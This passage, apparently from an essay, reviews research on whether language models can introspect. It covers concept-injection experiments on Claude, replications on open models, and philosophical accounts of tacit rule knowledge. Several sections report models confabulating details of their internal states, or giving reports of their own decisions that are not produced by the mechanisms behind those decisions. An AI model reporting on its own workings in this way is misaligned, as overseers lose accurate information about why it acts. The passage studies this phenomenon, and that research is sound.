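Lindsey tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by changing those states. He obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a comparable text without them. He then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

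In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied at once that it had noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. It could not have inferred this from its own writing, because it had not yet written anything that the pattern could have affected. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Ferrara (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials where Lindsey had planted nothing. Lindsey adds that the models may have made up other details in their replies, such as how intense the thought felt.

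He also tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer as if Claude had written it, then asked Claude about it. Claude called it an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. So Claude's judgment about what it had intended depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how well the word fitted the conversation.

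Singh and colleagues accept that the planting experiment tests for something an outsider can't see, but they offer a simpler explanation of the model's success. A model might notice that something is unusual without noticing that the unusual thing is in its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual only in the trials where the activations had been changed. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

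The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, since outsiders have no access to their activations. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, behaved much as Claude had in the original test. They often detected planted concepts and seldom raised false alarms, but they also often said that someone had planted a thought when only the prompt was odd. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

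Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the input, before the model had processed them, did as well as the models. With labels unrelated to the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The models therefore didn't need access to their activations to succeed in the original experiment.

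Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments don't establish introspection, but they don't claim that models can't introspect. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large, and be right every time without representing anything about itself. To rule this out, they want evidence from inside the model that a separate process represents the model's other states.

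Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access, rather than an alternative to it, if the change is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. They planted a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Three small models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten places.

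The researchers then found attention heads that produced these answers. One group, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports any place. One or two router heads in a later layer help select which place. When the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a trial with a change in one place and the router heads' outputs from a trial with a change in another, the model usually named the second place. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded. But the researchers had chosen the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best, and one of the models often reported a change when there was none.

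Ferrara had found no such ability in eight open models from seven developers. In more than 78,000 measurements, he asked models whether anything in their computation had changed, and their answers distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance. Yet in the two models where he had calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe detected them from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model he trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, even for kinds of change absent from its training. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it expressed differed somewhat between real and sham changes. Chan's participants showed roughly the opposite pattern, with knowledge that was evident in their answers but not in their confidence.

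The conflict between Ferrara's results and those of Zou and colleagues may come from where and how strongly they changed the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model with 32 billion weights which of nine sentences they had altered by changing its activations. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but 37.7% of the time when they made a change of the same relative strength a few layers later. A model's failure at one layer and strength is therefore weak evidence that it can't report changes.

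Rubin and colleagues also found that success at this task may require very little. Early in training, a probe could identify the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy while the model's own answers were at chance. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. A large change leaves an obvious trace in almost any network of this kind. A model that learns to report that trace may still be unable to report anything else about itself, including the states that make it choose a plural verb, which nobody planted.

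### A common cause of deciding and reporting

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, returned to hidden preferences and asked whether one part of the model produces both the choices and the reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters but never trained it to report anything. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation between choices and intended weights was 0.92, and the correlation between reports and choices was 0.83. The model learned to act on the preferences before it could state them accurately.

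Removing the trained changes layer by layer suggested that the preferences had moved to earlier layers in the meantime. Perhaps the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. In support of this, a smaller model that reported its preferences badly after normal training did much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

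To test for a shared cause, they took the model as it was at each of these two stages and taught both versions the preferences of one new character by adding a small set of extra weights. They repeated this for 32 characters, which gave 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to choosing, which gave a list of scores d, and how much it contributed to reporting, which gave a list r. They compared the lists by

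similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two lists have nothing in common.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the extra weights mattered most at layer 38 for both reporting and choosing. In the inaccurate models, they mattered most at layer 38 for reporting and at layer 49 for choosing.

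These scores only estimate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened on the models directly. They kept only the groups of extra weights that had mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many groups as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report about how it decides can share a cause with the decisions. It has limits, some of which Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. A model with accurate reports and a low score may be what they call a "correct confabulator". The comparison also doesn't isolate accuracy completely, because every accurate model was built on a version with three times as much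 earlier training. That training might have brought the two tasks closer together for some other reason. Another limit is that five numbers for each character are much simpler than a grammar.

### What true, false and missing reports imply

On the dispositional view, GPT-3 knew the rule about lizards if it was disposed to sort strings as the rule requires, whatever it said afterwards. Its failure to state the rule means only that the knowledge was implicit. A correct statement would add a disposition to state the rule, making the knowledge explicit as well. A false statement wouldn't change how the model is disposed to sort. False statements are more awkward for someone like Dennett, who ascribes whatever states best predict everything a system does, including what it says about itself. He would probably have to say that Claude knows how to add but has a false belief about how it does so.

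On the internal-state view, a model can also know a rule that it can't state. Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge is cut off from the rest of her beliefs, so he would expect her to be silent about it or to describe it wrongly. Claude's account of carrying shows only that what it says about addition doesn't come from the mechanism it uses to add, not that it lacks a general mechanism for addition. Ferrara found information in the activations of models that could not report it, so a model's silence about a rule is weak evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

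A true report is evidence of tacit knowledge only if the state that produces the behaviour also helps to produce the report. Otherwise the model may be repeating a fact it learned separately, or guessing correctly what a system like itself would do. When the state does help to produce the report, the report gives evidence about the cause of the behaviour that no test of conformity could. But the state is then no longer cut off in the way Evans and Stich described, because the model can use it for something besides the task it was learned for. Between 1,000 and 3,000 steps of training, Qwen3-32B's choices hardly changed, while its knowledge of the characters' preferences went from largely implicit to largely explicit.

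Quine's standard gives a different result, because he held that a rule guides only someone who can state it. By that standard, a model that can't state its rules isn't guided by them, however general its mechanisms are. Claude's answer about carrying shows that being able to state a rule isn't enough to be guided by it. Claude can state the rule for carrying, and its sums conform to it, but the rule did not produce them. Quine's schoolboys might likewise recite Jespersen's grammar correctly but speak English out of habits they picked up from each other.

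Nobody has tried the corresponding experiment on a rule of grammar that a model learned from ordinary text. Researchers could change the weighted sum that carries the subject's number to the verb, then check whether only the verb changed or whether the model's explanation of why the verb should be plural changed too. If the explanation stayed the same, it would probably come from what the model had read about grammar.
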